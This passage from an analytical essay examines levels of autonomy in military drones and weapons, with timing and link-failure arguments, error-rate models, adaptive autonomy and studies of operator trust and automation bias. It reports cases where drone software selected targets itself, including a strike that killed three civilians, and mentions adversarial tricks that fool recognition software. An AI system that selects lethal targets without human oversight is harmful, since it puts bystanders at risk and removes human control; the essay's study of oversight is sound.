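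A drone that can watch a road for 20 minutes gives its crew about 70 times as long as the ship has. The crew can follow a lorry, see who gets out, check with troops nearby and wait for other traffic to pass. A two-minute approval would use a tenth of that time. Software might identify the lorry in a second, but the crew has time to approve an attack, so time pressure is no reason to let the software attack without approval.

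Theunissen and Suarez describe a similar division within a single unmanned aircraft. When a collision is less than a minute away, the software acts alone, because the link may fail or the pilot may respond too slowly. For more distant conflicts, it presents possible manoeuvres and the pilot chooses. Predictions further ahead are less certain and produce more false alarms, so the pilot may do best to wait or to ask the other aircraft for its intentions. Waiting also helps the crew of the road-watching drone, but the ship loses its chance to shoot if it waits.

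Speed is a common argument for giving machines more control over attacks. The advocacy group ARI, in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), calls for urgent policy attention to the spread of autonomy into cities and ground operations, but accepts that AI can shorten the decision cycle by processing information faster than any human team. How much this helps depends on which step is slow. If a crew takes ten minutes to find a lorry and ten seconds to approve the attack, automating the search can save far more time than automating the approval.

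### The radio link

Theunissen and Suarez point out that the capacity, delay and reliability of the communications link affect the lowest level of autonomy designers can choose. If video reaches a remote pilot one second late and the pilot's command takes another second to arrive, a drone flying at 30 metres per second moves 60 metres before it responds. It therefore needs onboard software to keep it stable and clear of obstacles, even if a person makes every decision about the attack.

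Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that most unmanned vehicles today need a continuous link to an operator. Jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can break this link, and most of the vehicles then crash or drift off course.

This is a strong argument for letting software fly and navigate, but a weaker one for letting it decide to fire, because a drone that cannot receive permission can still hold its fire. But an enemy can then prevent attacks by jamming the link. Crews can sometimes avoid the choice by using a drone that unwinds a fibre-optic cable behind it, which radio jamming does not affect. More autonomy does not always reduce the need for communication. Kuptel and Williams note that a vehicle may need fewer commands from its operator but more data from other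 vehicles and sensors.

### How many vehicles one operator can handle

Researchers use a simple formula to estimate an operator's "fan-out", the number of vehicles one person can control, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it alone again.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

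If a drone can search unattended for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of the operator's attention, fan-out is (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6. A pilot who steers an FPV drone by hand cannot neglect it, so fan-out is 1.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the vehicles take turns and leaves out the time the operator needs to switch between them. If the operator needs 30 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, interaction time rises to 2.5 minutes and fan-out falls to 5. Drones that watch the same road are likely to find the same convoy at the same time. If six of them request approval at once and each decision takes two minutes, the last request waits ten minutes before the operator starts on it.

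Crews in Ukraine are far from operating six drones per person. CSIS reports that hitting a target with one FPV drone typically takes three to six people. One pilots the drone, and the others watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, prepare the payload and decide whether to attack. Fan-out covers only the pilot's part of the work. If software let one pilot handle six drones, the engineer would still have six payloads to prepare and the commander would still have six attacks to consider.

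Bondar and Mande conclude that software is the only solution. It can take over much of the piloting and coordination, but the staff savings depend on how much work remains for everyone else. Kuptel and Williams expected autonomy to reduce operators' workload and fatigue, but found too little evidence to claim that it generally saves money.

The commander can also check only so many targets, and changing from approval to veto does not raise that limit. Suppose a proper check takes 30 seconds, so the commander can check at most 120 targets an hour, while the drones propose 200. Under human approval, either the other 80 have to wait or the commander checks less carefully, whereas under human veto the drones attack those 80 without any check.

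### Clutter, civilians and the kind of target

Clutter means objects that resemble a target or hide it. It affects how often the software's alerts are right, even if the software's error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose the software flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. In a desert with ten vehicles of each kind, it will flag an average of 9.5 military vehicles and 0.2 civilian ones, so about 2% of its alerts will be wrong. On a busy road with ten military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it will flag an average of 9.5 and 20, so about two-thirds of its alerts will be wrong. A commander who would accept human veto in the desert therefore has good reason to require human approval on the road.

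Commanders can change the conditions of an attack instead of the weapon's level of autonomy. In another chapter of the same NATO book, Mark Roorda, a Dutch marine officer and legal scholar, lists ways to make an attack more predictable. Commanders can shrink the area, shorten the time between decision and effect, gather more intelligence, warn civilians or keep traffic out. They can also limit the weapon to types of target that do not resemble anything civilian nearby. Roorda argues that a weapon has to suit only the situation in which people intend to use it. Paradoxically, he adds, commanders may restrict a sophisticated weapon more than a simple one because they find the sophisticated one harder to predict.

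The kind of target matters because machines can measure some properties more easily than others. A missile's speed and path distinguish it from most civilian objects, and nobody is on board. Software may recognise a lorry's model, but that is not enough to establish whether it is carrying shells or a family. With people, the decision often depends on their behaviour. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer or someone trying to surrender, and his status can change in a second.

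The task is even harder outside armed conflict. In policing, as Kuptel and Williams explain, the use of lethal force depends on what a person is doing, not on whether they belong to an enemy force. A machine would have to judge how immediate the danger is and whether milder means would work. If it couldn't, a human would need to be involved. A machine gun that can safely be allowed to fire at incoming missiles unless a human vetoes it may therefore need remote control when the same unit uses it to guard a gate.

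### The cost of a mistake

Mistakes in searching are usually reversible. If software flies the drone over the wrong field, the crew loses some time and fuel, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong lorry. The same drone can therefore have a high level of autonomy for searching and a low level for deciding to fire.

The last chance to prevent a mistake may come well before the explosion. Roorda calls this the point of no return, after which people can no longer influence the violent effects. A sniper reaches it when pulling the trigger. The crew of a cruise missile that can be redirected in flight reaches it when redirection is no longer possible. If a vehicle hunts for tanks in an area and attacks without further human involvement, the point of no return is its launch, perhaps an hour before it finds a tank. The commander must judge at launch what could enter the area during that hour.

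Aviation engineers quantify how much a human check reduces risk. In Theunissen and Suarez's example, the target for automatic landings is at most one catastrophic accident in a billion landings. In one arrangement, the pilot must look for the runway by the time the aircraft reaches 100 feet and can call off the landing. Engineers assume in the safety analysis that the pilot cuts the risk tenfold, so the automatic system is allowed up to one accident in 100 million landings. Without that assumption, the system must meet the full target alone.

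The same reasoning applies to weapons. Suppose a commander accepts one wrong engagement in 1,000 attacks. If the operator catches nine out of ten wrong targets, the software can propose a wrong target at most once in 100 attacks. If the operator catches only half, the limit is once in 500. But a tenfold credit from aviation may be far too generous for a drone. A pilot who looks out of the window has evidence independent of the landing system, while a drone operator often sees the same picture that caused the software's error.

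Holding fire can also be a mistake. Jeffrey Caton, a former US Air Force officer, cites British doctrine on C-RAM in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2015 survey for the U.S. Army War College. C-RAM defended bases in Afghanistan by shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. According to the doctrine, the damage that could result from not using C-RAM's automatic mode justified the expected collateral damage from using it.

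Suppose 100 shells are fired at a base. The defence lets 10 through in automatic mode but 40 if an operator must approve each shot. If each shell that gets through injures 0.2 people on average, automatic mode prevents six injuries. By this measure, it is the better choice if its mistakes injure fewer than six additional people. When nobody is shelling the base, automatic mode prevents no injuries but may still endanger a passing aircraft, so the crew has a reason to change the level as the threat changes.

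### Changing levels during a mission

Adjustable autonomy means that a function's level of autonomy can change while the vehicle is operating. The operator may change it by command, or the vehicle may change it under preset conditions. A drone might require human approval over open country and switch to remote control when it crosses a village boundary. A ship might require approval for every shot in peacetime and switch to human veto when its radar detects several missiles at once.

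One risk of switching between levels is that the operator mistakes which level is active. Theunissen and Suarez recount the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 whose crew thought they had entered an angle of descent but had entered a vertical speed. The aircraft descended much too steeply and hit a hill. Pilots had already made the same error in at least six reported incidents, and the interface was later changed to make it less likely. An operator could similarly think that a drone is waiting for approval when it is set to attack unless vetoed. The control station therefore has to make the current level obvious, and the operator should have to deliberately confirm any change that gives the machine more authority to fire.

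Operators also need time to take over. An operator who has been watching five other drones cannot immediately make a good decision about the sixth. A vehicle designed to hand control back near civilians must do so early enough for the operator to understand the situation, or hold fire until the operator does.

In rare cases, removing human control may be the safest change. Theunissen and Suarez suggest that designers may want to lock out the pilot in the last moments of an automatic escape manoeuvre, when an unnecessary intervention is more likely to cause an accident than letting the manoeuvre continue. Locking out the operator is harder to justify for an attack, because doing nothing is often an option for a weapon but not for an aircraft close to the ground.

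### When the link fails

Designers have to decide in advance what a vehicle will do when it loses its link to the operator, who can no longer give it instructions. It can return, wait, abort or continue against an approved target.

If a vehicle loses its control link, returning preserves it, but an enemy may follow it back to its crew. Waiting gives the link a chance to recover, but a small drone with five minutes of battery left cannot wait for long, and a ground vehicle that stops may be captured with its weapon. The Predator and Global Hawk, two large American drones, can keep to their planned route without a link. Theunissen and Suarez explain that such aircraft may also climb to regain a line of sight or head back to base.

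Aborting means giving up the attack, and it requires preparation. A loitering munition that is already diving needs enough height and power to pull up, or an empty place to crash, and it may have neither when it is close to the target.

A drone that continues towards an approved target when jamming cuts its link can still complete the attack, but the approval becomes less reliable with time. If the drone is 90 seconds away when the link fails, a lorry driving at 60 km/h may be 1.5 km from where the operator approved the attack, perhaps beside a school. Designers can attach conditions to the approval, such as a time limit, a boundary and unbroken tracking, and have the drone abort if any is not met. If the drone loses the lorry and picks another, it has moved to full autonomy, which Directive 3000.09 restricts.

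One possible set of rules for the drone watching a road would be:

| Situation | Flying | Identifying the target | Deciding to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the way to the road | Software follows the route | Not in use | Weapon locked |
| Over open road, link working | Software flies the search pattern | Software proposes, the operator checks the video | Human approval |
| Over a village | Software follows the operator's route | Operator | Weapon locked |
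| Link fails before approval | Software circles for three minutes, then returns | Software only records video | Weapon locked |
| Link fails after approval | Software follows the approved vehicle | Software checks that it is still the same vehicle | Attack continues for up to 20 seconds inside the marked area, otherwise aborts |

### Caton's case for autonomy that varies with context

The drone in this table has no single level of autonomy. Caton, following the Defense Science Board, argues that the Defense Department should stop sorting weapons into fixed categories and treat autonomy as something that varies with the mission and its circumstances. At the time, the United States treated an aircraft as either autonomous or remotely controlled, although one that flies on autopilot while a person controls its camera is partly both.

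Caton also distinguishes planned autonomy, as when a crew orders a drone to search without help, from unintentional autonomy, which can result from a malfunction, interference or an enemy attack on the vehicle or its link. He therefore wants designers to provide fail-safe modes for every part of a mission, including those in which they expect a human to be in control. A remotely controlled vehicle may need a good plan for losing contact with its operator even more than one designed to work alone.

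He also recommends extending Directive 3000.09 to unarmed vehicles that could cause damage if they malfunction or lose their link. For example, an automated supply lorry that runs into a crowd can do as much harm as a stray weapon.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Schraagen, 2024) borrows from "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason within limits instead of being perfectly rational, and argues that autonomy in weapons needs the same qualification.

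Variable autonomy makes approval harder, because the ministry has to specify which levels it allows in which conditions, who may change them and what happens when the vehicle misclassifies the conditions. The village rule in the table, for example, works only if the drone can locate the village, and jamming can falsify the drone's position. Testers have to examine the changes between levels as well as each level.

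## How does the trust required change from one level to the next?

A higher level of autonomy requires more trust in the machine, but it also changes what people have to trust. A pilot who flies a drone by remote control depends on the radio link and the picture on the screen. A commander who launches a fully autonomous drone needs neither, but depends on the software, the limits of the mission and a forecast of what the drone will meet. When a human operator must approve an attack or can veto it, much of the trust goes to the operator, who must catch the software's mistakes.

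### Remote control: the link and the picture

Under remote control, the operator relies on the camera, the drone's reported position, the communications link and the weapon's aim. If one of these fails, the attack usually does too, and the operator often knows at once because the screen goes blank or the drone stops responding. Failures that leave a plausible picture are more dangerous. A frozen image may show an empty yard that children have since entered, and false satellite navigation signals may lead the operator to a similar building in the wrong village.

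Even with a perfect link, the image may not show enough detail. At a distance of 2 km, a thermal camera with a 20-degree field of view covers a width of about 705 metres. If the image is 640 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.1 metres, and a seven-metre lorry is about six pixels long. The operator can see that something is there, but has to judge whether it is military from its movements or someone else's report. The commander trusts the operator to recognise when the image isn't good enough to make that judgement.

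In the researcher Thomas Curtin's experience, designers who build more complex missions into autonomous vehicles often overlook navigation and communication, and the missions fail as a result. George Galdorisi, a retired US Navy captain, relays this warning in *The Rise of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). Navigation matters at every level, since a drone that chooses its own targets but misjudges its position by a kilometre will search the wrong area.

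### Human approval: the proposal and the operator's attention

Under human approval, the operator also relies on the software to make sound proposals and to leave out nothing important. The operator can reject a bad proposal but is unlikely to notice if the software misses a launcher behind a barn.

The operator's check is only as good as the evidence the operator can judge independently. *Found, Hit, Already Without an Operator* (Martyshchenko, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian user who praises AI for detecting a target from a kilometre away when the user may not see it at all. This is a great help in searching, but if the user still can't see the target when approving an attack, the approval adds almost nothing to the software's assessment.

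Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's battle-network programmes, wants to limit what the service expects from AI, at least at first. He explains in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that with narrow uses, people still have a fairly good intuition of what the results should look like and can check the machine's work. For example, an officer who knows there are about ten tanks in a valley will doubt software that reports forty. But nobody has a similar intuition about how software should rank 500 buildings using data no single person has seen.

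Galdorisi proposes that an unmanned vehicle should give its operator a "pros and cons" decision matrix before it fires. This could help, but not if every entry depends on the same identification. For example, if the software mistakes a grain lorry for a rocket launcher, the matrix will list destroying a rocket launcher as a reason to fire.

The commander relies on the operator to pay attention, which takes time. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. When a human must approve each attack, delay is at least safe for bystanders, because the weapon doesn't fire if the operator falls behind. Bystanders are in danger if the operator keeps up by approving attacks without looking.

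### Human veto: noticing and stopping an error in time

To prevent a wrong engagement under human veto, the operator must notice the attack, judge correctly that it is wrong and send the command in time. The link must then carry the command and the weapon must obey it. Here are some illustrative chances of success:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The operator notices the attack | 95% |
| The operator judges that it is wrong | 90% |
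| The operator acts in time | 80% |
| The link and the weapon respond | 95% |
| All four | 65% |

Each step works most of the time, but about a third of wrong attacks still go ahead. Under human approval, the same operator could stop 90% of wrong attacks. The weapon would wait if the operator was inattentive or slow, or if the link was dead, so only the operator's judgement would matter, provided that the operator never approved an attack without looking.

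Under human veto, a supervisor who loses the communications link can no longer prevent an attack, whereas a remote pilot who loses it usually can no longer carry one out. The commander also has to trust the operator's willingness to intervene. A sailor with seconds left to overrule a missile defence system may hesitate too long, because overruling it could save an airliner or lose the ship.

### Full autonomy: the machine, its limits and the commander's foresight

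Under full autonomy, the last human judgement comes before the weapon starts its mission. In Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, David Danks, a philosopher who studies trust in weapons, considers this judgement essential. He wants a human to examine the system and its surroundings and make a go/no-go decision, knowing that the weapon may be impossible to recall. He is wary of an off button because the enemy would try hard to trigger it.

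The commander has to trust the software to recognise targets and the weapon to stay within its operating envelope, and must also foresee what else might enter that envelope. Suppose civilian lorries resembling the target enter the search area at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one arrives during a 40-minute mission is 1 − e^(−40/240), or about 15%. If the mission lasts only ten minutes, the chance is about 4%. The software is equally good in both cases, but the commander needs to trust it less on the shorter mission because it is less likely to have to distinguish a lorry from the target.

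Danks doubts that software can make up for a poor forecast. He thinks engineers are very good at building systems that are reliable in particular contexts, but not necessarily systems that recognise which context they are in or when it has changed. An enemy can also change the context deliberately. In Danks's example, pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a self-driving car's software read it as a speed limit sign. He calls this "passive hacking" because nobody touches the car's code. A commander who relies on a fully autonomous weapon has to allow for similar tricks with vehicles and buildings.

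Tim McFarland writes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers often speak of trust, which accepts some uncertainty about what a system will do, while legal discussions usually focus on whether humans can control it. Under full autonomy, a commander can control the system only in advance, by limiting the area, time and targets. The tighter these limits are, the less the commander has to trust the system.

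Krause describes a related trade-off between self-sufficiency (how well a machine can cope without help) and self-direction (how free it is to make its own decisions). Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle encourages people to trust it too much, while giving it less wastes some of its ability. Even if a machine has a great deal of both, a rare error can be disastrous because there is little human oversight. Moving a weapon from human approval to full autonomy gives it more freedom without making it more capable.

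### How often can the machine be wrong?

A simple model generalises the earlier example of an operator who catches nine out of ten wrong targets. Let p be the share of the machine's proposed attacks that are wrong, and let c be the share of those that a human stops. Wrong engagements then happen in

p × (1 − c)

of all proposed attacks. If the commander tolerates a rate of at most r, then p(1 − c) ≤ r, so

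p ≤ r ÷ (1 − c)

The table shows the results if the commander tolerates one wrong engagement in 10,000 proposed attacks. All the numbers are illustrative, and no military has published a tolerated rate that applies to every weapon.

| Share of wrong attacks a human stops (c) | Highest acceptable p | Wrong proposals allowed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
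| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

If a human check that catches 90% of the software's errors is removed, the software must make one-tenth as many errors to keep the overall error rate the same. If the check catches only half the errors, the software must make half as many.

The level of autonomy isn't a term in the formula, but it affects how easily an operator can stop an error. The operator in the earlier example stops 90% of wrong attacks under human approval and 65% under human veto, so the highest acceptable p falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,500. The software therefore has to be about 3.5 times as reliable with the same operator and link. Operators also differ, and a careless one who approves attacks may stop fewer errors than an alert one with a veto.

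One limit of the model is that the software's error rate, p, and the operator's chance of catching an error, c, are not independent. Experiments on automation bias have found that people who rarely see a mistake tend to check less. Suppose better software cuts p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, but the operator checks less and c falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The rate of wrong engagements then rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 8,000.

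Assuming that c is high is also risky. Lee and See cite a laboratory study in which one group detected 53.4% of the automation's failures and another only 18.7%. Surprisingly, the better group had scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation. If operators stopped wrong attacks at those rates, the highest acceptable p would be about 1 in 4,700 for the better group and 1 in 8,100 for the other. The laboratory task did not involve weapons, so these figures only illustrate how much the highest acceptable p depends on the operator.

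Humans also stop correct attacks, and the formula leaves this out. Suppose one of 1,000 proposed attacks is wrong. An operator who stops 90% of wrong attacks and 5% of right ones will prevent 0.9 wrong attacks on average, but also about 50 right ones. That may be acceptable if the target is a lorry that the crew can find again tomorrow. For a ship under missile attack, 50 missed interceptions could be far worse than one mistaken shot.

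The model also gives only an average, which doesn't show whether errors tend to happen together. Suppose a swarm of 100 drones attacks without any human check, and each drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a wrong engagement per mission. If their errors are independent, two or more drones will attack the wrong object in only about 1 mission in 20,000. But the drones may all run the same software, and a fault in it could make all 100 attack the wrong objects at once. If that happened in 1 mission in 10,000, the average error rate would be the same, but an operator who can stop one bad attack may not be able to stop 100 simultaneously.

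Faults can also come from combining parts that work well separately. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies related to trust in autonomous weapons, concludes that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operation, partly because subsystems may interact unpredictably. Even an average error probability p as low as 1 in 10,000 is difficult to establish, because measuring such rare errors takes a great many trials.

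### Why a 99% accurate detector can be wrong half the time

As on the busy road described earlier, clutter can make p much higher than 1% even if a manufacturer advertises its detector as 99% accurate. Suppose there are 1,000 objects in an area, of which 10 are targets. The detector flags 99% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

| | Number present | Share flagged | Number flagged |
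|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Other objects | 990 | 1% | 9.9 |

Half of the flagged objects are not targets, so if the weapon proposes to attack everything it flags, p is 0.5. To keep wrong engagements to 1 in 10,000 proposed attacks, the operator could mistakenly approve no more than 1 in 5,000 of the false proposals. That standard is implausible for a person who must check hundreds of blurred images.

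Better software could bring p down to 1 in 1,000 in the same area, but only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than about one in 100,000 of the other objects. A weapon with no human check needs a p of 1 in 10,000, so its detector could wrongly flag only about one in a million.

It may be easier to reduce the number of other objects. If scouts find a field that contains the 10 targets and only 10 other objects, the same detector will flag on average 9.9 targets and 0.1 other objects, so about 1% of its proposals will be wrong. The commander can thus make the weapon more trustworthy without changing the software, because choosing a better operating envelope makes its proposals 50 times less likely to be wrong.

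A second detector with the same error rates could also bring p down to about 1% in the original area, but only if the weapon attacked just the objects that both flagged and the detectors' errors were independent. Two cameras pointed at the same convincing decoy will probably make the same mistake, whereas a radar or a nearby soldier might not.

### What trust rests on

Even if a machine is reliable enough, people need some way to know that it is. Lee and See identify three kinds of information on which trust in automation can rest. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable and predictable it is. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

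For a drone that recognises vehicles, performance information might be that it correctly identified 480 of 500 vehicles last month. Process information might be that it depends on engine heat, so it performs poorly on vehicles parked overnight. Purpose information might be that its designers meant it for columns on open roads, not for villages.

A remote pilot can mostly get by with performance information, since any failure to respond soon becomes obvious. An operator who approves attacks also needs to understand the process to know which proposals to doubt. Under full autonomy, purpose becomes crucial because no operator will be there to notice that the weapon is somewhere its designers did not intend. The commander has to know the limits of its intended use before launching it.

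Lee and See point out that trust resting on one basis can be fragile. A crew that knows only a drone's success rate cannot tell whether a strange mistake was a rare accident or a sign that the software fails whenever there is snow, so it may abandon a good system or keep using a bad one. Machine learning makes this worse because, as Krause notes, even the designers of some models can't explain why a model reached a particular decision, which leaves users with little information about process.

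Lee and See also describe two ways trust can be too crude. Trust has poor resolution if large differences in a machine's ability produce only small differences in trust. It lacks specificity if people do not distinguish between the machine's functions, or between the conditions in which it works well and badly. For example, a crew that has watched a drone fly perfectly for a month may conclude that it is also good at recognising tanks.

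Operators see too few errors in everyday use to judge whether a weapon is reliable enough for full autonomy. An operator who receives ten proposals a day will see a wrong one every 100 days on average if the error rate is 1 in 1,000. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, that becomes every 1,000 days, or nearly three years. Most operators would never notice the difference, although it could determine whether the weapon is fit to attack without a human check. They have to depend on testers to measure it.

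Trust in a machine includes trust in institutions. Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that American service members' trust in working with AI depends on regulatory oversight as well as on a machine's technical specifications and perceived effectiveness. The British think tank RUSI says commanders must trust the surrounding organisation as well as an AI system's purpose, inputs, process and outputs.

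### Can soldiers trust a weapon as they trust each other?

Danks and Heather Roff argue in *Trust but Verify* (2018) that reliability may not be enough. In their slides on the same subject, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they distinguish "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions. Soldiers need only this kind of trust in a rifle, which just has to be predictable and reliable. Thick trust means understanding why somebody acts, which lets people rely on each other in new situations. Soldiers need it in their comrades because training can't cover everything that may happen in battle.

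Roff and Danks think that autonomous weapons fit neither category. They mean weapons that select and attack targets without a human, adapt to changes in context and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. Soldiers can't develop thin trust in such a weapon because it may do something new even in a familiar setting. They can't easily develop thick trust either, because the weapon lacks the human beliefs and desires that would explain its actions. Roff and Danks conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

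They suggest three remedies and think armed forces may need all of them. A specialist handler could get to know the weapon, much as a dog handler knows a military dog. The whole unit could train with it, starting with low-risk missions. Armed forces could also change how they develop and buy such weapons so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

The comparison with dogs is only partly convincing. A dog's character changes slowly, while a software update can change how a drone behaves overnight and make the handler's experience misleading. But what a handler learns about one drone may apply to a thousand others with the same software, which is not true of dogs.

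The argument is strongest for the adaptive, planning machines that Roff and Danks describe, which they thought probably did not yet exist. A weapon can be fully autonomous, in the sense of having no human check, without those abilities. Users of a landmine or a Harpy can predict what kind of object will trigger an attack. Thin trust may be enough for such weapons if the operating envelope excludes anything other than the intended targets that could trigger them.

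A commander can vary the trust required by changing the area or duration of a mission, so the binary choice that Cools and Maathuis present is too simple. In their account, reliability and predictability are sufficient if people regard autonomous weapons as tools, but the threshold for trust is higher if people regard them as moral agents. Danks ties predictability to what the user intended. If someone orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces, its exact path matters less than whether it identifies the same people as hostile as the user would.

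### Do commanders still trust software only to fly?

In the 2010s, John Jackson, another retired US Navy captain, argued in Force India that the acceptable degree of autonomy depends largely on trust. People ride a lift up 60 floors without questioning the machinery. Commanders similarly let software fly an aircraft between waypoints or keep it over a target. But according to Jackson, they would not let it choose targets and launch weapons, because there was neither the political will nor the trust to do so.

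Galdorisi insisted in 2016 that an operator must be in the loop before an unmanned vehicle fires. In *Fielding Unmanned Systems Warfighters Can Employ*, Galdorisi and Volner (2018) recommended that designers aim for "augmented intelligence", which helps an operator fight more effectively, instead of complete autonomy. They pointed to carmakers, who had shifted some of their interest from building fully driverless cars to assisting drivers as safety and ethical concerns emerged.

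Even then, the division between automated flying and human-controlled firing had exceptions. Ships' missile defences could fire without approval for each shot, and the Harpy chose which radar to attack. Galdorisi quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who believed that only humans should decide to use lethal force but wanted machines to protect against attacks at machine speed. Jackson's account was mainly accurate for large unmanned aircraft that attacked ground targets.

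Some drones have already attacked without a person choosing the specific target. A Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes this as a one-off test two years earlier. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian findings reported by The Insider, its operators had directed it towards a petrol station, but AI selected the target near the end of the flight. Meduza (2026) reports that the drone had no antenna for contact with an operator, so nobody could have vetoed the attack.

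Commanders in these cases may not trust such software as much as they trust an autopilot. In the model, a commander can accept a less reliable weapon by tolerating a higher rate of wrong engagements, r. A force that cares little about civilian deaths, or expects to find only enemy soldiers in an area, may launch a drone that it doesn't much trust to choose targets. Jamming adds to the temptation, because a force may prefer an unreliable attack to none. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

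Jackson's distinction still describes most practice in December 2026. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) points out that humans have usually planned the attacks in which drones use AI for the final stage. The ICRC also finds that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time.

The political will that Jackson found lacking has grown in the United States. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command and that each armed service will set up its own component. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the plan. Trust may take longer to develop. Tucker (2026)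 writes in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents.

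## Do people trust these machines too much or too little?

People do both. In experiments, they often defer to a machine when they cannot check its advice, even if the advice is random. When they can see the target themselves, they may ignore the machine even if it is right. This is a problem for weapons, because an operator's approval is most needed when the operator has the poorest view.

Few of the experiments involve soldiers. Some simulate a decision to shoot, while others study cockpit, air traffic control or office-like tasks and apply to weapons only by analogy.

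### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated a drone strike in which a robot gave random advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. The robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

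In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed, little better than chance. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed themselves in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that responded in a text box, and in 67.9% with a talking humanoid.

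Some deference was reasonable, since someone who is right 65% of the time should switch if the adviser is right 80% of the time, and participants in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They were wrong to believe this without evidence. The robot had told them it was fallible, but they never learned which answers were correct, so they couldn't discover that it was guessing.

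Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification, and they did not recruit soldiers, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a trained crew would defer to the software. But an operator who must approve an attack on a blurred shape is in a similar position, with a weak impression of the target and a confident label from the software.

### Does knowing about AI help?

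Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of switching their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

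The result is a less clear measure of automation bias because it counts every switch, including switches to the right answer. The sample also included few experts, since only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve compares different people, so it can't show that a soldier taking a course on AI would first become more reliant and then less so.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error rates come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

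| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The 3.9% figure understates how easily they were misled, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds it covers and could not mislead anyone in them. The 8.3% figure is more relevant to weapons because it is the share of wrong recommendations that changed a cadet's answer for the worse.

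The reason the cadets did better is less clear. The public scored 52% in practice on a question with two possible answers, so many were probably guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped but acknowledge they can't prove it.

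They also conclude that both groups showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The 44% figure probably exaggerates this aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so there should be about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis uses 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had nothing to change.

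### Officers who ignored the labels

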